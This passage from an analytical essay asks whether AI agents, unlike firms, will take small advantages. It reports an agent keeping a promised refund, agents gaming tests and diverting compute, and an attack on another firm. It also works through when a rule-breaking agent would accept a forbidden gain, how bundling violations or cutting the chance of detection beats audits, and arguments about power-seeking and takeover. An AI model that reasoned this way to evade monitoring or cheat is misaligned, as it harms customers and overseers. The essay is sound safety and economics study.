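A small shop that needs eight years of visitors to detect a slight rise in its purchase rate would need just as many if an AI agent ran it, because more intelligence can't replace data that nobody has collected. But if copies of the agent ran 1,000 similar shops and shared their results, they could collect that much data in about three days. Current models also have trouble deciding what to try. Like Alchian's grasshopper on its rock, the language models in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) searched greedily for the best settings. This worked when there were many good solutions, but they did worse than a standard optimization program when the best solution was isolated. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that had to choose its own tasks kept repeating itself and failed to save what it would need later. The researchers blamed its training,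 which had prepared it to solve one assigned problem at a time, and thought different training could produce much better open-ended agents.

Copying AI agents should reduce the fixed cost of optimizing more than any other cost. Denton's city utility was right not to open a trading desk for a gain of at most $270,000 a year. If it could rent a competent bidding agent for $50,000, the gain would be worth pursuing. Owners would still have to check the agent's work, and Grace points out that a system people can't verify is costly to use even when it behaves well. For a small firm, this might be the largest remaining cost.

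An AI agent's competing aims depend heavily on its training. The managers who told McCann and Shinkle that they held their prices down out of fairness could have raised them. Similarly, when Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to do so, it refused and gave moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do, but the shortcut experiment measured actions and found large differences between models, nearly all of which could finish the tasks honestly. That suggests the differences came from training more than from ability.

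The strength of a competing goal matters too. Thorstad describes a possible form of misalignment he calls rapid swamping, in which an agent dislikes disempowering people but values another goal so much that achieving enough of it outweighs the dislike. Suppose an agent treats breaking a promise as a loss of $10,000. It will pay every $3 refund it has promised but break a promise to gain $20,000. An agent that treats keeping promises as a fixed rule will keep them in both cases.

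Firms also hold back because rivals, governments and customers would resist. An AI agent faces similar resistance from whoever monitors it and can switch it off. But governments can control corporations partly because large organizations act slowly, and an agent that acts in seconds leaves less time to respond. Resistance should also matter less as an agent's power grows, which fits Tarsney's view that the idea of power as a convergent goal is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

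### The manager's threshold, rerun for an agent

The manager kept 1 per cent of any gain and her effort cost her $5,000, so she ignored every gain below $500,000. If her effort had cost $1, she would have ignored only gains below $100. An agent that values the whole gain and spends $1 of computing time acts on any gain above $1, a threshold 500,000 times lower than the manager's.

Now suppose that some gains involve breaking a rule. If there is a probability *q* that someone catches the agent, and being caught costs it *P*, it takes a gain of *G* only if

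**G > $1 + *q* × *P***

With a penalty of $10 million, the threshold depends on the chance of detection.

| Chance of being caught | Smallest forbidden gain worth taking |
|---|---|
| None | $1 |
| 0.1% | $10,001 |
| 1% | $100,001 |
| 5% | $500,001 |

A 5 per cent chance of detection therefore brings the threshold back to the manager's level. If the agent also has to give back the gain when caught, the threshold rises to about $526,000.

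The penalty doesn't make the agent behave like the manager, though. She ignores any gain below $500,000, whether it comes from a cheaper flour supplier or a dishonest scheme, while the agent still takes every permitted gain above $1. Its owner might be very happy with thousands of small legitimate savings and no minor crimes. But the threshold is less effective if the agent can combine its violations. If a single audit would reveal them all, a scheme that takes $1,000 a thousand times brings in $1 million for one expected penalty of $500,000. And an agent that learned to cut the chance of detection from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower its threshold for violations to $10,001.

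Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same reasoning, which Gary Becker developed for crime in 1968, to the training of AI models. One model, the solver, does a task, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the work. The solver does better to be honest when

**chance of an audit × (reward for honest work − reward when caught) > gain from cheating**

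The auditor responds to incentives too, so if a heavy penalty makes cheating rare, it has little reason to keep checking. Suppose it earns 10 for catching a cheat, loses 1 for each audit and loses 2 for a false accusation. It is indifferent to checking when the solver is honest 75 per cent of the time, because each audit then brings an average gain of 2.5 from catching cheats, an average loss of 1.5 from false accusations and a loss of 1 for the audit itself. In the model's equilibrium, doubling the gap between the solver's honest reward and its punishment halves the number of audits but leaves cheating at 25 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues think training may never settle at that equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training. With a small code-writing model, their method reduced confident but wrong answers by up to 52 per cent.

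A penalty also has to be something the agent wants to avoid. The manager feared losing a job worth $2 million to her, but an agent may not care about money or about being replaced. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities for AI agents, called A-corps, so that agents would acquire resources in ways visible to the law. A court could then confiscate an A-corp's assets or dissolve it. This would deter only agents that want to keep their resources, a tendency that also makes people worry about them. An agent's own aversion to cheating would deter it even when nobody could catch it, because the agent always knows what it has done. If that aversion is worth $500,000, the threshold for cheating stays at $500,001 however good the agent becomes at hiding.

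### Selection by markets, by training and by customers

In the earlier model, a firm with a 1 per cent advantage in profit could take thousands of years to displace its rival. Training can act on such small differences much faster. In one common method, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose each round raises the odds of a better habit over a worse one by 0.1 per cent. By the formula for competing firms, the better habit would then take about 4,400 rounds to go from 10 to 90 per cent of attempts. At 1,000 rounds a day, this would take less than five days.

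Training also meets some of Winter's conditions better than markets do. A copied model keeps its habits exactly, whereas a growing firm has to teach its methods to new staff. But training can strengthen only habits that the model sometimes shows, and only if they affect the score. If the score depends only on an agent's final bank balance, withholding a promised $3 refund raises it slightly, though the difference may be too small to distinguish from luck. If the score also takes the agent's emails into account and includes a heavy penalty for broken promises, training should remove the habit.

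Customers select AI agents as well, and they see less than a developer does. The owner of a vending machine might choose the model with the highest balance without knowing that it had lied to suppliers. Even if she finds out, she may not mind when the harm falls on other people. But a customer surprised by an agent may switch to a duller one, which is the preference Grace describes.

Researchers disagree about how far this selection resembles evolution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection among AI systems will favour drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that selection can be more or less Darwinian. They compare people who choose which AI systems to keep and copy to animal breeders, who can select for docility, rather than to a natural environment. They agree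 with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that use AI to produce more AI. If people can't fully see how these systems work, machines that divert production towards making more machines displace those that serve the firms' customers. In the model's only stable market outcome, human consumption falls to catastrophic levels. Competition doesn't eliminate machines that neglect human interests here, because selection acts on what the machines promote.

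In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) keeps the agent's goals fixed and asks whether prices can restrain it. In his model, an agent divides its firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the task, and each extra hour of computing spent on the task raises the score by less than the one before.

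Suppose an hour of useful work is worth $2 to the agent, and after *b* hours on the unauthorized task, another hour there is worth 60/(10 + *b*) dollars. The agent diverts 20 hours, because another hour is then worth $2 in either use. If agents at every firm do the same, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable. If an hour of useful work becomes worth $3 to the agent, it diverts only 10 hours. At $6 or more, it would divert none.

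This discipline can fail if diversion makes a disaster more likely for everyone. Pinter cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as an example of one firm's agents harming another firm. If the risk of a shared disaster lowers the expected value of useful work by a tenth, from $3 to $2.70 an hour, without changing the agent's test score, the agent diverts about 12 hours instead of 10, which raises the risk further. The economy can settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion, but they were in effect estimating how often systems like themselves would misbehave.

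### Arguing from firms in both directions

Firms neglected small advantages because of particular costs, incentives and gaps in information, and they stopped when those changed. Bing pursued tiny gains once tests were easy to run, and some Sialkot football makers and the iron-ore mines took gains they had neglected when a small payment or a new rival gave them a reason to. So even though highly capable firms have ignored small advantages, we have little reason to expect the same of highly capable AI agents that don't face the same obstacles.

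The opposite inference, that an agent without human limitations will take every advantage it finds, assumes that only those limitations held firms back. In the shortcut experiment, breaking the rules took little effort, yet neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 336 runs between them. But Opus 4.6 kept a customer's refund of a few dollars when Andon Labs instructed it to maximize profit. Acting took little effort in both cases, but the instructions and situations differed, so neither result alone shows how the model treats small advantages in general.

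Corporations' failure to take over the world is also poor evidence about agents that might be able to. No corporation has had a realistic chance, so a ruthless one would have held back just as a scrupulous one would. The unclaimed tax refunds are more informative, because firms could have had the money by filing a form. Evidence from firms is strongest where the gain was easy to get, and a superhuman agent would have many more easy gains available than any firm has had.
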